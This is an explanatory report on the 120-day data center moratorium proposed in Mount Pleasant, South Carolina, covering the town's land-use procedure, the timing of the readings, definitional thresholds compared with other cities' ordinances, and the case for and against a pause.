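# The temporary data center moratorium ordinance in Mount Pleasant, South Carolina

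## The town, its rule-making procedure and the kinds of data center

The temporary data center moratorium ordinance went before the town council of Mount Pleasant, South Carolina, a suburb of Charleston, in September 2026. It would suspend requests related to data centers, the buildings that house computer servers, for 120 days while the town studies the facilities and decides what restrictions it wants. The council was due to hold the first of two required votes on September 8, according to the Charleston City Paper.

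### The town

Mount Pleasant lies in Charleston County, across the Cooper River from the city of Charleston. Its population was 90,801 in 2020, according to BCDCOG's *Town of Mount Pleasant*, a directory entry from the regional council of governments. That was about a third more than the 67,843 counted in the 2010 census. The town council had already used its powers over land to slow this growth before data centers came up. An ordinance text from the Town of Mount Pleasant (2023) extended a building permit allocation system, which rations the permits available to builders.

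Mount Pleasant Waterworks provides the town's drinking water and sewer service. Investor-owned Dominion Energy South Carolina and customer-owned Berkeley Electric Cooperative supply its electricity. The council directly controls land use, but it runs neither power supplier, and how much load they could carry is a separate question from zoning.

The council as a body holds that control. The town has the council form of government under South Carolina law, and voters elect the council at large, without party labels, for four-year terms. The *South Carolina Code of Laws* gives all of a municipality's powers to its council unless another law provides otherwise. A town administrator, Eric DeMoura, heads the staff. BCDCOG's April 2026 directory, *Town of Mount Pleasant* (2026), lists terms ending in November 2027 or November 2029. A 120-day pause adopted in the fall of 2026 would therefore expire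 before the next regular election, and the members who voted on it would ordinarily still be in office to vote on any rules that followed.

### How the town makes a land-use rule

A land-use rule in Mount Pleasant normally passes through six stages: a staff draft, the Planning Commission, the Planning Committee, a public hearing, a first reading and a second reading. State law governs the commission's role, the hearing and the readings. The committee stage is the council's own arrangement, since the state code lets each council set its rules and order of business.

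State law requires a sponsor to introduce every proposed ordinance in writing and in the form required for final adoption, so the council must vote on finished wording. The process can start without an application from a landowner. The Mount Pleasant Planning Commission's *Rules of Procedure* (2023) reserve a place on the commission's agenda for matters submitted by the council or town staff, after applications from the public. A commission member can also propose an item, but needs a co-sponsor, at least one meeting's lead time and a vote of the commission to include it.

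Under the town code, published by American Legal Publishing, the mayor and council appoint nine residents to the Planning Commission. Their declared policy is to consider only people who have lived in the town for at least a year. Members serve without pay. The *South Carolina Local Government Comprehensive Planning Enabling Act of 1994* requires the commission to prepare zoning ordinances and revisions and recommend them to the council, but the commission cannot enact them.

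At the commission's public hearings, the chair reads the item's title, staff present the item, any applicant has ten minutes, and then the public speaks. Only then do members ask questions. After the applicant and staff have had a chance to respond, the chair closes the hearing, and the members deliberate and vote in public. If there is a quorum, a majority of the members present and qualified to vote decides. The commission can approve an item, approve it with conditions, defer it or deny it. It recommended the data center moratorium, as the Charleston radio station WTMA reported in *Mt. Pleasant Planning Commission recommends 120 day data center moratorium* (2026).

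The Planning Committee, easily confused with the Planning Commission, consists of council members who discuss planning matters before the full council votes on them. No one can serve on both bodies, because state law bars anyone who holds elected office in a municipality from sitting on its planning commission. Residents can speak to either body, but the commission's appointed members have only an advisory vote, while the committee's members will later vote on the ordinance itself.

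The stages can overlap. The committee planned to discuss data centers again on October 5, nearly four weeks after the date set for the first reading, according to WTMA's *Mount Pleasant committee revisits data center issues as moratorium advances* (2026).

#### The public hearing

Section 6-29-760 of the state code requires a town council to hold a public hearing, or authorize the planning commission to hold it instead, before the town enacts or amends any zoning regulation or map. The town must advertise the hearing under its own lawful procedure or, if it has none, publish the time and place in a newspaper of general circulation at least 15 days ahead. If the town keeps a list of groups that want to hear about zoning proceedings, it must also mail them notice. Rezoning particular land also requires signs on or next to the property, visible from each public road that borders it, but a town-wide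 rule does not single out a parcel where a sign could be posted.

The same section limits how the council can change the text after the hearing. Before departing from the commission's recommendation, the council must send the change back to the commission for review. The commission must report within a period set by ordinance, which cannot exceed 30 days. If it misses the deadline, the law treats it as having approved the change. For example, if the hearing persuaded council members to exempt a class of small server rooms that the recommended text had covered, the review could delay them by up to a month.

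If the town has substantially complied with the notice requirements, nobody may challenge the notice or the validity of a zoning regulation more than 60 days after the council's decision. The proposed moratorium would last 120 days, twice as long as that period.

All of this plainly applies to permanent zoning rules for data centers. It is less clear whether it also applies to a moratorium, because a pause on applications doesn't change the list of permitted uses. The answer depends on the legal basis for the pause. The permit allocation text shows one way the town has handled a restriction on building. Its recitals describe review by the Planning Commission, public input, recommendations to the council and a public hearing in December 2023, all before the council made its decision.

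#### The two readings

The last two stages are votes of the full council. Under Section 5-7-270, an ordinance becomes law only after two readings at least six days apart. According to the Municipal Association of South Carolina's *What Is a 'Reading' When Adopting an Ordinance?*, this requirement is meant to ensure that the council considers the proposal at more than one public meeting and that the public has adequate notice before final approval. In separate guidance, the association counts each of the six days as a complete 24-hour period and adds that a council must hold a third reading if its local rules call for one.

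The statute does not define "reading." Karen LeCraft Henderson concluded in an opinion letter from the state Attorney General's office that reciting an ordinance's title aloud can be enough. An ordinance remains a proposal until it passes the second vote, although South Carolina courts give some weight to a zoning change already under formal consideration.

In practice, the gap between the votes is usually much longer than six days. The regional directory lists the council's regular meetings on the second Tuesday of each month, so they are four or five weeks apart. The mayor or a majority of the members can call a special meeting to shorten the wait.

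State law also has a faster procedure for public emergencies affecting life, health, safety or property. Two-thirds of the members present can pass an emergency ordinance that takes effect at once, without readings, a hearing or notice, but it expires automatically on the 61st day after enactment. A council that wanted a 120-day moratorium therefore had to use the slower procedure or pass successive emergency ordinances and defend each as a response to an emergency.

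To have permanent rules in force by the end of the 120-day pause, the town would have to take them through the same stages. Newspaper notice takes 15 days, sending a revised text back to the commission takes up to 30, and regular meetings are four or five weeks apart, which adds up to roughly 75 days. That would leave staff about six weeks to study data centers and write the first draft. They could have more time, since some steps can overlap and a special meeting would shorten the wait.

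### What a data center is, and how sizes differ

A data center is a building, or part of one, that houses computer servers for storing and processing data, along with their power supply and cooling equipment. When someone plays a video online, a server in a data center retrieves the file and sends it. The servers run day and night and turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so the cooling equipment is as necessary as the computers. Most sites also keep backup power for outages.

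City of Charlotte's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), which explains the North Carolina city's own moratorium, uses the term for anything from a small server closet in an office to a hyperscale site with its own buildings. Charlotte's development code is somewhat narrower. It covers "telecommunications and data storage facilities" that only employees enter, including telephone switching systems, cloud storage and server farms.

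Three trade terms help to sort the range, and they describe a site's purpose as much as its size.

- An edge data center is a small site placed close to the people or devices it serves, so that data has less distance to travel and responses come faster.
- A colocation data center is a shared building. Its operator provides space, power, cooling and security, and the customers install their own servers.
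- A hyperscale data center is a very large facility, often a campus of several buildings, that serves a major cloud computing or artificial intelligence company.

The usual measure of a data center's size is its electrical power, in megawatts (MW). An average American home draws a little over one kilowatt, averaged over a year, so one megawatt (1,000 kilowatts) equals the average use of very roughly 800 homes.

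Charlotte had one project of each kind when it was considering its pause. In a presentation to a council committee on June 1, 2026, the City of Charlotte (2026) listed their floor areas and expected power capacities. The last column here gives the ratio of the two.

| Project | Type | Data center floor area | Expected capacity | Watts per square foot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Tower | Edge | Up to 40,000 sq ft | 3 MW | 75 |
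| Digital Uptown | Colocation | 165,000 sq ft | 12 MW | 73 |
| Digital Moore's Chapel | Hyperscale | 2,340,000 sq ft | 400 MW | 171 |

The hyperscale campus, which also has 224,000 square feet of offices, has about 14 times the floor area of the colocation building and 33 times its power capacity. Floor area is a poor measure of electrical demand, even among the largest sites. A fourth project on Charlotte's list, AREP Powerhouse, has 1,250,100 square feet of data center space, little more than half the campus's, and an expected capacity of 300 to 500 MW. A rule that sorted data centers by square footage alone would rank Powerhouse and the campus in a way that does not match their power needs.

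If Mount Pleasant's 90,801 residents live about two and a half to a household, the town has some 36,000 homes, which together draw around 45 MW on average. The edge site would add about 7 percent to that, and the colocation building about a quarter. The hyperscale campus at full capacity would draw nearly nine times as much as all the homes in town. These comparisons are rough, because a site may not reach its full capacity and homes use far more than their average on a hot afternoon. But the campus would still draw far more than the other two sites under any plausible correction.

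Charlotte's list also shows that a project's size does not determine whether a moratorium stops it. City staff expected the pause to delay only the 3 MW edge site, which still needed a rezoning. The 400 MW campus was exempt because the city council had approved its zoning plan in 2025. That approval gave the developer a vested right, a legally protected right to finish under the rules in force at the time. The colocation building was also exempt because it was a by-right project, which the zoning already allowed without a discretionary vote, and had reached the permitting stage.

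## The ordinance's terms, votes and timetable

The proposed ordinance would suspend for 120 days what the Charleston City Paper calls "data center-related requests." Searches found no ordinance text, staff report, agenda or minutes, so the newspaper's summary is the fullest available account of its terms.

### What the proposal would do

The stated reasons for the proposal are that data centers can be very noisy and can place heavy demands on water and electricity. During the pause, town leaders and staff would gather information about possible environmental effects and decide "what restrictions, if any," to adopt. They would also try to avoid accidentally affecting smaller, business-related data facilities. The newspaper's wording suggests that this last aim applies to any later restrictions. A small business that needed a permit during the 120 days could not count on an exemption from the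 pause itself.

The summary does not specify whether the "requests" the town would stop handling are for rezonings, special exceptions or building permits. The existing rules could allow some data centers in certain districts without a council vote, so a developer with land in one of those districts could proceed if the pause covered only rezonings. To stop such a project, the ordinance would have to cover the permits that staff issue.

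The summary also does not specify whether the town would refuse new applications or accept them and hold them until the pause ended. It does not state whether the pause applied to pending applications. It gives no effective date and mentions no appeal or extension clause.

At a council discussion before the September meeting, Mayor Will Haynie said that hyperscale data centers "are not going to be coming to Mount Pleasant" and that the moratorium would make sure of it. But the moratorium would last only 120 days. After that, a developer could apply under the town's current rules unless the council had adopted new ones. Haynie's promise therefore depends on permanent restrictions, which the proposal treats as a question still to be studied.

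Mount Pleasant's moratorium is short compared with others in South Carolina. Chester County approved a six-month moratorium, one and a half times as long (WSOC-TV, *Chester County approves 6-month data center moratorium*, 2026), and Spartanburg County's council gave initial approval to a one-year moratorium (*SC counties are enacting data center moratoriums*, 2026).

### The recommendation and the readings

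WTMA reported the 120-day recommendation on August 31, 2026. Its headline attributes the recommendation to the Planning Commission, but the one-sentence text mentions only "Mount Pleasant officials" and gives no vote count or meeting date.

The station may have confused the commission with the council's own Planning Committee in its headline. The item appeared on Monday, August 31, eight days before the council's September 8 meeting. The committee's October meeting was also on a Monday, eight days before the council's next regular meeting on October 13. If the committee usually meets the week before the council, it may well have met on August 31. But the station may instead have been reporting a commission vote from some days earlier, and the headline is the only direct evidence of who made the recommendation. Only a recommendation from the commission would count toward the state's zoning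 procedure.

No record has been found of what happened at the first reading scheduled for September 8, including any vote count or remarks by members. No report has been found of a second reading or of the ordinance's status in early December 2026.

The next dated event is the committee's October 5 meeting. WTMA announced that morning that the meeting was coming "after steps were taken toward enacting a pause." That wording could describe either a successful first reading or a recommendation followed by a postponed vote. It suggests that the council had not finished enacting the ordinance, and so that no special meeting had completed the process in September.

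The station said the committee's subject was data center development in general. The members may have meant to start work on the permanent rules, revise the moratorium before its second reading, or both. If the state's zoning procedure applies to the moratorium, the commission might have to review any revision, which could push the second reading from October to November.

### When the pause would end

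The moratorium's end date depends on when its 120 days begin. If they began at the scheduled first reading on September 8, the moratorium would end on January 6, 2027. But the ordinance still needed a second reading, so that date would apply only if the text backdated the term. The first regular meeting at which the council could have held the second reading was October 13, and a moratorium starting then would end on February 10, 2027.

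The council must also hold two readings of any permanent rules within the same period to avoid a gap between the moratorium and those rules. The table shows how this would work for four possible starting dates, all regular meeting days, assuming that the council calls no special meetings and that new rules take effect on passage.

| Pause begins | 120 days end | Latest first reading of permanent rules | Latest second reading |
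|---|---|---|---|
| September 8, 2026 | January 6, 2027 | November 10, 2026 | December 8, 2026 |
| October 13, 2026 | February 10, 2027 | January 12, 2027 | February 9, 2027 |
| November 10, 2026 | March 10, 2027 | February 9, 2027 | March 9, 2027 |
| December 8, 2026 | April 7, 2027 | February 9, 2027 | March 9, 2027 |

If the pause began on October 13, the council's last chance to adopt the new rules would come one day before the pause ended. Postponing either reading even once would leave a gap of about four weeks, because the next regular meeting is on March 9. During that gap, developers could file requests under the old rules, unless the courts let the town hold them to the new rules it was still considering.

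If the town held the public hearing on January 12, just before the first reading, and relied on the state's default notice rule, the newspaper notice would have to appear by December 28. Staff would need a draft ready for the commission well before then, during a period that includes Thanksgiving and Christmas.

A pause adopted on December 8 would end four weeks later than one adopted on November 10, but the council's last meeting before it expired would still be March 9. The April meeting is on the 13th, six days after the later pause would end.

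The council could also extend the pause, but unless the ordinance provides a simpler way, an extension would need two readings and the dates in the table would apply to it. With an October 13 start, the council would have to decide by its January meeting, when the pause would be about three-quarters over, whether it needed more time.

If the pause began on October 13, it was in its eighth week on December 5, 2026, with 67 days left. If the council had not yet held the second reading, its next regular opportunity was December 8.

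## Which facilities the pause should cover

Mount Pleasant wants to stop large data centers without stopping the server rooms that ordinary businesses run. But an accounting firm with a rack of servers in a cooled closet and a backup battery has the same basic equipment as a hyperscale campus, on a tiny scale. If the ordinance pauses "data center" requests without defining the term, whoever receives a permit application has to decide which kind of facility it is for.

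Loose wording makes this problem worse. A zoning proposal from DeKalb County, Georgia (2025), described a data center as a "physical room, building, or facility" that houses infrastructure. Unless other language narrows it, "room" covers the accounting firm's closet. In Jacksonville, Illinois, a council committee was still comparing two drafts of a one-year moratorium at the end of November 2026, and the definition was one of the unresolved issues, according to WLDS's *Jacksonville Alderman discusses Data Center Moratorium Ordinance proposal* (2026). Moore County, Tennessee, intends to exempt small data centers such as the one at the county high school from its moratorium, according to The Moore County News' *Planning and Zoning sends data center moratorium to council*.

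### Ways to draw the line

#### Electrical capacity

A threshold in megawatts comes closest to measuring the burden on the power supply, and it roughly tracks heat and cooling. Savannah, Georgia, chose 10 MW for its draft moratorium. Bloomington, Illinois, pauses proposals for data centers that would use more than 5 MW, according to Seils's *Bloomington extends data center moratorium by 2 years* (2026). Both thresholds are well below the size of hyperscale sites. Older ones typically connected at 20 to 50 MW, and utilities now receive requests for campuses of 300 to 1,000 MW, according to Central Pines Regional Council's *Defining Data Centers* (2026), a guide for North Carolina towns.

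Capacity is hard to check from an ordinary building application because a floor plan doesn't show it. The City of Savannah would rely on design documents, engineering specifications and the developer's application for utility service. The utility application is probably the best of these, since a developer who understates the load there risks not getting the power the site needs. A town can also ask the utilities directly. Rush County, Indiana (2026) requires letters from them confirming that they have enough capacity and are willing to serve the site.

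The load can also grow after approval. Central Pines Regional Council advises towns to expect a ramp schedule, which is a table of how much power the project will need over time. A threshold based only on the first year's load would not cover a campus that started small and grew past it later.

#### Floor area

Floor area is the easiest test to apply because staff can measure it from the plans without help from a utility. There is no agreed threshold. Groton, Connecticut, used 5,000 square feet for its moratorium and 12,500 for a later ban, according to the AI Now Institute's *Enact a Temporary Pause on New Data Center Developments (Moratoriums)*.

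Champaign County, Illinois, set a 10,000-square-foot threshold for its one-year moratorium. Planning director John Hall told the television station WAND that none of the county's existing data centers exceeded 2,000 square feet, while a new hyperscale center could easily have 50,000 square feet of processing area. The threshold falls between those sizes. Mount Pleasant could set its own the same way after surveying its existing server rooms.

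The ordinance must also specify which area counts toward the size threshold. CU-CitizenAccess' *Champaign County put brakes on mystery data centers* (2026) reports that the county counts processing space, so offices and equipment yards do not push a building over the threshold. Gross floor area is simpler to measure but would include them.

The bigger weakness is that power density varies, by more than twofold among the Charlotte projects. Central Pines Regional Council warns that data centers built for artificial intelligence can draw a great deal of power even when they are small in area. At the Charlotte densities, a 10,000-square-foot data center would need between 0.7 and 1.7 MW, and denser equipment would raise that.

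#### Principal or accessory use

Zoning codes commonly distinguish a property's principal use, its main purpose, from accessory uses that support it. Servers are an accessory use in a hospital but the principal use of a colocation building. In October 2026, the council of Lexington, Kentucky, advanced an amendment to its permanent code that would remove "computer and data processing centers" as a principal use, according to the City of Lexington's *Data Centers in Lexington* (2026).

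This test is easy to apply when the rest of the building shows what the servers are for. It is harder to apply to a stand-alone building that its owner says supports the company's own operations. Staff would have to rely on the applicant's description, and the use could change later. For example, a bank that leased out half its racks would be running a colocation business in the same building, possibly without needing a new permit.

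#### Exempt uses

A town can instead define data centers broadly and list exemptions. In a June 1 presentation, Charlotte's staff proposed exempting facilities that mainly support the internal operations of a business, government body, healthcare provider or telecommunications provider, as long as data processing was not "a primary service to off-site users" (City of Charlotte, 2026).

Exemptions for named categories are quick to check, since a hospital, for example, can show its license. But a list covers only the facilities its drafters thought of, while a general exemption for internal use can cover too many. A technology company could claim that exemption for a large campus that trains its own artificial intelligence models, because no outside customer uses the servers. A size limit would prevent this.

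### The wording in Savannah, Mattoon and Charlotte

Savannah's draft moratorium was on the city council's agenda for August 27, 2026, and staff recommended approving it (City of Savannah, *Adoption of an Ordinance Imposing a Temporary Moratorium*, 2026). The agenda item predates any vote. The draft combines several of these tests, defining a data center as a "facility whose primary purpose is housing computer systems, servers, networking equipment" and related infrastructure, and a large-scale one as having an "aggregate designed electrical load capacity" of 10 MW or more.

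Under a separate rule, the City of Savannah would pause any conversion to a data center, "regardless of Electrical Capacity," if the building is 200,000 square feet or more and was "originally constructed, designed, or most recently used" for warehousing, manufacturing or similar purposes. But the draft also exempts all data centers under 10 MW, with no exception for conversions. Under a literal reading, a 5 MW conversion of a large warehouse is both paused and exempt. The city probably meant to pause it, since the draft states the "regardless" rule twice, but an applicant could argue otherwise.

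The city council of Mattoon, Illinois, voted unanimously for a one-year pause (Baumann, 2026, *Mattoon Data Center Moratorium*). The pause uses a single size threshold, covering "new data center developments larger than 21,780 square feet" (City of Mattoon, 2026, *City Council Passes Data Center Moratorium*). That is exactly half an acre, a unit for land, but it is unclear from the city's summary whether the threshold applies to the building, the server space or the site. If it applies to the site, the pause would cover even a very small data center on a one-acre lot. The summary refers to a definition of "data center" in the city's rules but does not include it.

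Charlotte's moratorium has no size threshold and relies on the functional definition in the city's development code. The city's wording covers "a facility, accessed only by employees, that houses computer systems and associated components" for sending and receiving information, and includes telephone switching systems among its examples. No adopted text has been found showing whether the council kept the exemption its staff proposed.

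### Five test cases

The table applies the three definitions to five hypothetical applications in Mount Pleasant. The edge and colocation sites are the same sizes as real Charlotte projects, and the other sizes are assumptions. All five are new applications with no vested rights. Mattoon's limit is taken to mean the floor area devoted to the data center.

| Hypothetical application | Savannah draft | Mattoon | Charlotte |
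|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital server room, 2,000 sq ft, 0.2 MW | Not caught | Not caught | Unclear |
| Telephone exchange, 15,000 sq ft, 1 MW | Not caught | Not caught | Caught |
| Edge site in a commercial park, 40,000 sq ft, 3 MW | Not caught | Caught | Caught |
| Colocation building, 165,000 sq ft, 12 MW | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Vacant store converted to servers, 120,000 sq ft, 9 MW | Not caught | Caught | Caught |

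Setting aside any doubt about its status, the colocation building is the only one treated the same way under every definition. Whether Charlotte's definition covers the hospital depends on what counts as the "facility." The building as a whole falls outside the definition because patients and visitors enter it, but the server room might not, because only employees enter it. The staff's proposed exemption would have excluded the hospital from the pause.

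That exemption would help the telephone exchange less, because Charlotte's definition names telephone switching, and an exchange exists to serve customers elsewhere, so it may fail the condition about off-site users. Savannah's draft avoids the problem by exempting telecommunications facilities regulated under a Georgia statute. A South Carolina town that copied the clause would have to cite a law that applies there instead.

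Whether the edge site falls under Mattoon's size limit depends on how tightly the developer packs the servers. At the density of Charlotte's hyperscale campus, 3 MW would fit into about 17,500 square feet, which is under the limit, with no change in electrical demand.

Neither of Savannah's rules would cover the vacant store. The conversion rule doesn't apply because the store is too small and was never a warehouse or factory. Even a 250,000-square-foot store would be exempt from that rule if it had been used only for retail. At 9 MW, the vacant store is also just below the general threshold. If the owner installed equipment at the hyperscale campus's density, the store would need about 20 MW and Savannah would pause it. To be sure of covering the store, Mount Pleasant would need to include former shops in a conversion rule or set a lower megawatt limit. It would also need to cover change-of-occupancy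 permits, as Savannah's draft does, because the owner of an existing building may need little new construction.

### Errors in either direction

An overly broad definition delays projects the town did not mean to stop. A hospital might have to postpone a new wing because the plans include a server room, or a telephone company might have to put off replacing an exchange. Staff would also spend part of the 120 days sorting harmless applications instead of studying large ones.

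A definition that is too narrow can miss the project that residents object to. WHQR's *Charlotte City Council to host public meeting on 150-day data center moratorium* (2026) reports that Charlotte's dispute grew partly out of American Tower's request to add a small data center to its existing site on Hood Road, near a nature preserve. The project's expected capacity was 3 MW, so neither Bloomington's threshold nor Savannah's would have stopped it.

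Small drafting choices can have the same effect. Rush County's smallest tier covers data centers with less than 50,000 square feet "and/or" less than 5 MW. Because of the "or," a 40,000-square-foot building drawing 20 MW could qualify for the rules meant for the smallest sites.

Any threshold also gives developers a reason to split a project. Four 9 MW buildings on neighboring lots would together draw 36 MW, but each would be under a 10 MW limit. Under a floor-area limit like Mattoon's, eight buildings of just under 21,780 square feet each could together have more floor area than Charlotte's 165,000-square-foot colocation building. A developer can also apply for a small first phase during the pause and expand afterward.

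The City of Savannah's draft addresses this by treating data centers as one, and adding their capacities together, if they are within 1,000 feet of each other, share infrastructure such as a substation, or have common ownership or control, which can mean a 25 percent stake. It also prohibits dividing or phasing a project to avoid the limits. The city manager would decide disputed cases in writing, and an applicant could appeal to the mayor and aldermen.

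These rules would stop the four-building scheme, but the "or" makes them very broad. Two unrelated companies with 5 MW and 6 MW sites 900 feet apart would count as one large-scale data center. Four 3 MW edge sites scattered across the city under one owner would also count as one, even though no neighborhood had more than 3 MW. Requiring common control plus either closeness or shared equipment would catch most deliberate splitting without penalizing a company for its neighbor's project.

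Covering a server room by mistake could delay its owner by up to four months, while missing a data center could leave the town with it for decades. That favors a broader definition for the pause than for the permanent rules, as long as the pause is short. Charlotte's pause was supposed to last 150 days, but in October 2026 the council extended it to as late as October 18, 2027, for a total of more than 16 months. Bloomington's council added two years to its pause. A broad definition that is tolerable for 120 days would be much harder on local businesses over periods that long.

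### What Mount Pleasant has said

Mount Pleasant aims to spare "smaller business-related data facilities," according to a summary in the Charleston City Paper's *Mount Pleasant leaders to talk data center moratorium* (2026). This is the only reported language on which facilities the pause should cover. The article gives no threshold, definition or list of exemptions, and neither do WTMA's brief items on the August recommendation and the October committee meeting.

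"Smaller" points to a size limit, and "business-related" suggests servers that support some other business. The hospital's server room would meet both tests. The edge site is small by industry standards, but data processing is its business, so the phrase could be read to include or exclude it. Mayor Will Haynie's promise to keep out "hyperscale" data centers does not clarify how to treat the edge site, the 12 MW colocation building or the converted store, because all three are well below the usual hyperscale range.

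If the council wants to stop only what Haynie described, a 10 MW threshold and a rule against splitting projects would be enough. If it also wants to stop the edge site and the converted store, it would need a much lower limit, perhaps 1 or 2 MW, along with a primary-purpose test and an exemption for telephone exchanges. No reported remark by a council member indicates which option the town prefers.

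## The gap in the zoning code and the case for a pause

Mount Pleasant's zoning does not prohibit data centers. The Charleston City Paper reported that existing rules could allow some in the light industrial and economic development districts without further public input. Searches found no proposal to build one in the town, and the newspaper names none. The moratorium is a precaution against a possible future project, which makes the case for it harder to judge than if a developer had already applied.

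### What the current code allows

Section 156.304 of the town code, *Nonresidential Use Districts*, divides uses into permitted, conditional and special exception uses, and a separate Use Table assigns each use to a category. Searches did not find that table, so it is unclear which entry staff would apply to a data center, or whether any entry names one. If the newspaper is right that a data center would need no public input, it could not be a special exception in these districts, because special exceptions require a hearing. It would have to be either a permitted use or a conditional use with fixed conditions that staff can check themselves.

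A data center seems to fit the economic development district more easily than the light industrial district. The code reserves the light industrial district for manufacturing, processing or assembly, or for "large employment centers." A data center makes no goods and usually employs few people once it is built. A developer could argue that "processing" includes processing data, though the code lists the word alongside manufacturing and assembly. The economic development district is meant for businesses that get little of their revenue from the local economy and that diversify the town's economic base. A colocation building with customers in other states meets both criteria.

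The same clause also requires uses to be compatible with the Town of Mount Pleasant's *Economic Development Strategy 2013-2017* (2016), a plan whose term ended in 2017. Opponents of a data center could cite the plan too, because it puts residents' quality of life ahead of revenue. Neither side would win on the purpose clauses alone, because the Use Table decides which uses the town allows.

Buildings in both districts where a data center might go can normally rise to 35 feet, and in the economic development district a developer can build higher by showing that the business's unusual operations need it. The code's table of standards does not seem to limit floor area in either district. Its only caps on building size, 3,000 and 6,000 square feet, appear to belong to the districts for small offices and neighborhood shops.

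### The argument for a pause

The case for a moratorium has four premises, each open to challenge. The code has no rules written for data centers, and suitable rules take months to write. A developer who applied in the meantime could win approval under the old rules. A short pause does little harm. Searches found no record of a town official making the argument in this form, though the reasons given in the proposal largely overlap with it.

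#### Whether existing review is enough

A developer in either district needs design approval before the town will issue a building permit, and a windowless server hall the size of a supermarket would have difficulty meeting several of the standards. Section 156.310, *CDR-OD; Commercial Design Review Overlay District*, is meant to preserve the town's "traditional small village feel." Walls must generally be wood or look like wood. Roofs must be gabled or hipped, with flat sections only where mechanical equipment needs them, and long facades must be broken up. A new building must not dominate its neighbors "in an incompatible manner."

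Existing procedures have also stopped a data center elsewhere in the state. *A win, a loss, and a conversation on data centers in Spartanburg* (Knight, 2026) reports that Spartanburg County planners upheld the denial of one.

Mount Pleasant's design review controls how a building looks and where it sits on the lot, while the underlying zoning determines what it can be used for. The review's seven stated purposes include attractive buildings, safer traffic and less storm runoff, but none concerns noise, water supply or electricity, the town's reasons for wanting a pause. A developer could satisfy the reviewers with pitched roofs and wood-look siding and still run loud cooling equipment, unless a noise rule elsewhere in the code prevented it.

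The Design Review Board can also adjust the standards for an individual project. In the light industrial district, plain metal and concrete block are acceptable on parts of a building that cannot be seen from a public road or from land with different zoning. In the economic development district, the applicant can choose to have planning staff review the project instead of the board. A data center there could get its design approved without going before any board, which is close to what the City Paper described.

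So the existing review might make a large project smaller, more expensive or better looking, but it gives the town little basis for refusing the project because of the burdens the town is worried about.

#### Whether the council could write the rules directly

Other towns have skipped the pause. Leland and Shallotte, in coastal North Carolina, both adopted data center rules in early 2026, and *Towns Prep For Data Center Potential* (Dill, 2026) mentions no moratorium in either place. Salisbury, North Carolina, amended its development rules on June 2 to let developers apply for data centers, while the surrounding county adopted a one-year moratorium. Carolina Public Press reported that Salisbury's council acted at the request of the company that wanted to build, which makes the city's example less reassuring.

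This objection is especially strong in Mount Pleasant because the moratorium is an ordinance and needs two readings. In roughly the same time, the council might have passed a short amendment making data centers a special exception in the two districts, which, unlike the moratorium, would not expire after 120 days. The amendment would need a public hearing and the commission's review, which the moratorium may or may not need, but any extra time would be a matter of weeks.

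York County, South Carolina, tried something similar. Data centers had been a permitted use in its light industrial and industrial development zones, but in March 2026 the council began requiring a special exception for them, according to the Tega Cay Sun's *South Carolina Fails To Disclose Data Center Tax Breaks* (2026). Residents had been objecting to a campus that QTS was building near Lake Wylie. But a few months later the council supported a nine-month moratorium in a first vote, as WSOC-TV reported, and a neighbor of the site was still complaining that there were "no safeguards at the moment."

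York County's experience shows how a hearing can leave people unsatisfied, though it doesn't prove that special exceptions fail, because the QTS campus was already under construction and a new rule could do little about it. In a special exception case, the board checks whether the project meets conditions written into the ordinance, so a noisy project can pass if those conditions don't include a noise limit. Writing good conditions takes time, and a quick amendment would leave that work undone.

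The experience of Athens-Clarke County, Georgia, suggests that 120 days is enough to write a first set of rules but tight for a complete one. A resident spoke on the county's proposed rules at the planning commission on February 5, 2026, and the mayor and commissioners adopted them on April 7, about two months later. They immediately sent the planning commission back to draft more, according to Grady Newsource's *Athens Mayor, Commissioners To Decide Future Of Data Center Moratorium* (2026). The additions included energy and water plans, limits on size and clustering, and a plan for dismantling closed data centers.

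Mount Pleasant could also have adopted a size cap to exclude hyperscale data centers right away and studied the other types separately. Mayor Will Haynie had already ruled out hyperscale centers before the September meeting. If the council agrees, it hardly needs four months of study to write that cap. The study is more useful for edge sites, colocation buildings and converted stores.

#### Whether anyone is likely to apply

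A hyperscale campus needs more land than a built-up suburb can easily offer at a price a developer would pay. DC BLOX's *Charleston North Hyperscale Data Center Campus* page describes a 270 MW campus planned for neighboring Berkeley County, with three buildings containing 1,131,000 square feet of data halls on 64.5 acres in a new industrial park. A developer who can find a site like that has little reason to assemble one in Mount Pleasant. This remains a plausible guess about the market, because no inventory of the town's vacant light industrial or economic development land was found to check it against.

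The guess is much weaker for smaller facilities. At the Berkeley County project's ratio of floor area to land, a 165,000-square-foot colocation building like Charlotte's would need a little over nine acres, and a 40,000-square-foot edge site a little over two. Some facilities can go in existing buildings and need no new land. *Data Centers in CLT Region Updated* (2026), from the Charlotte-area industry group REBIC, gives the example of a 30,000-square-foot edge facility "tucked inside an office building." The City of Savannah was concerned enough about conversions to write a separate rule for large warehouses.

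Scarce land therefore protects the town best against the kind of data center that Haynie promised to keep out. That promise would probably hold for the next few months with or without a moratorium. The pause does change the prospects for mid-sized and small sites, on which the town's position is vaguest.

If an application arrived, the town could not delay it indefinitely while staff wrote new rules. Under the land development chapter of the Town of Mount Pleasant's *Mount Pleasant City Zoning Code*, the Planning Commission has 60 days to act on a sketch plan for subdividing land once the plan is eligible for consideration. If the commission does not act, the plan counts as approved unless the parties agree to more time. Staff face a similar deadline on the more detailed plat that follows. A data center on an existing lot would avoid these steps, but its owner could still quickly gain a two-year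 vested right under the town's vested rights chapter by obtaining a zoning permit or final design approval from staff.

The courts' pending ordinance rule might let the town refuse an application that conflicted with rules already under consideration. But the town would need to have such rules in progress, and searches found no draft. The Central Pines Regional Council advises North Carolina towns to set their standards in advance instead of negotiating them after a developer has applied. A moratorium gives a town without such standards time to set them before considering applications.

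#### What a pause costs

Danny Black heads the SouthernCarolina Alliance, an economic development group for seven counties in the south of the state. In *South Carolina Should Welcome Data Centers*, he argues that data centers attract venture capital, research institutions and training programs, which build on one another. An opinion piece from Who's On The Move, *Data centers can bring opportunities and revenue to South Carolina*, stresses tax revenue. It cites Dorchester County School District 2, which has a $6.6 million budget shortfall and could receive part of the revenue from new data centers. Robert Lazaro, who worked for Loudoun County, Virginia, when it began courting the industry, told Dill that data centers had allowed the county to lower its tax rate.

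These arguments support having data centers, but they don't show that a four-month delay would do much harm. There is no known applicant, so the town wouldn't be turning away any identifiable investment. The opinion piece also makes its case mainly for the rural areas that most need the revenue, which doesn't obviously describe Mount Pleasant.

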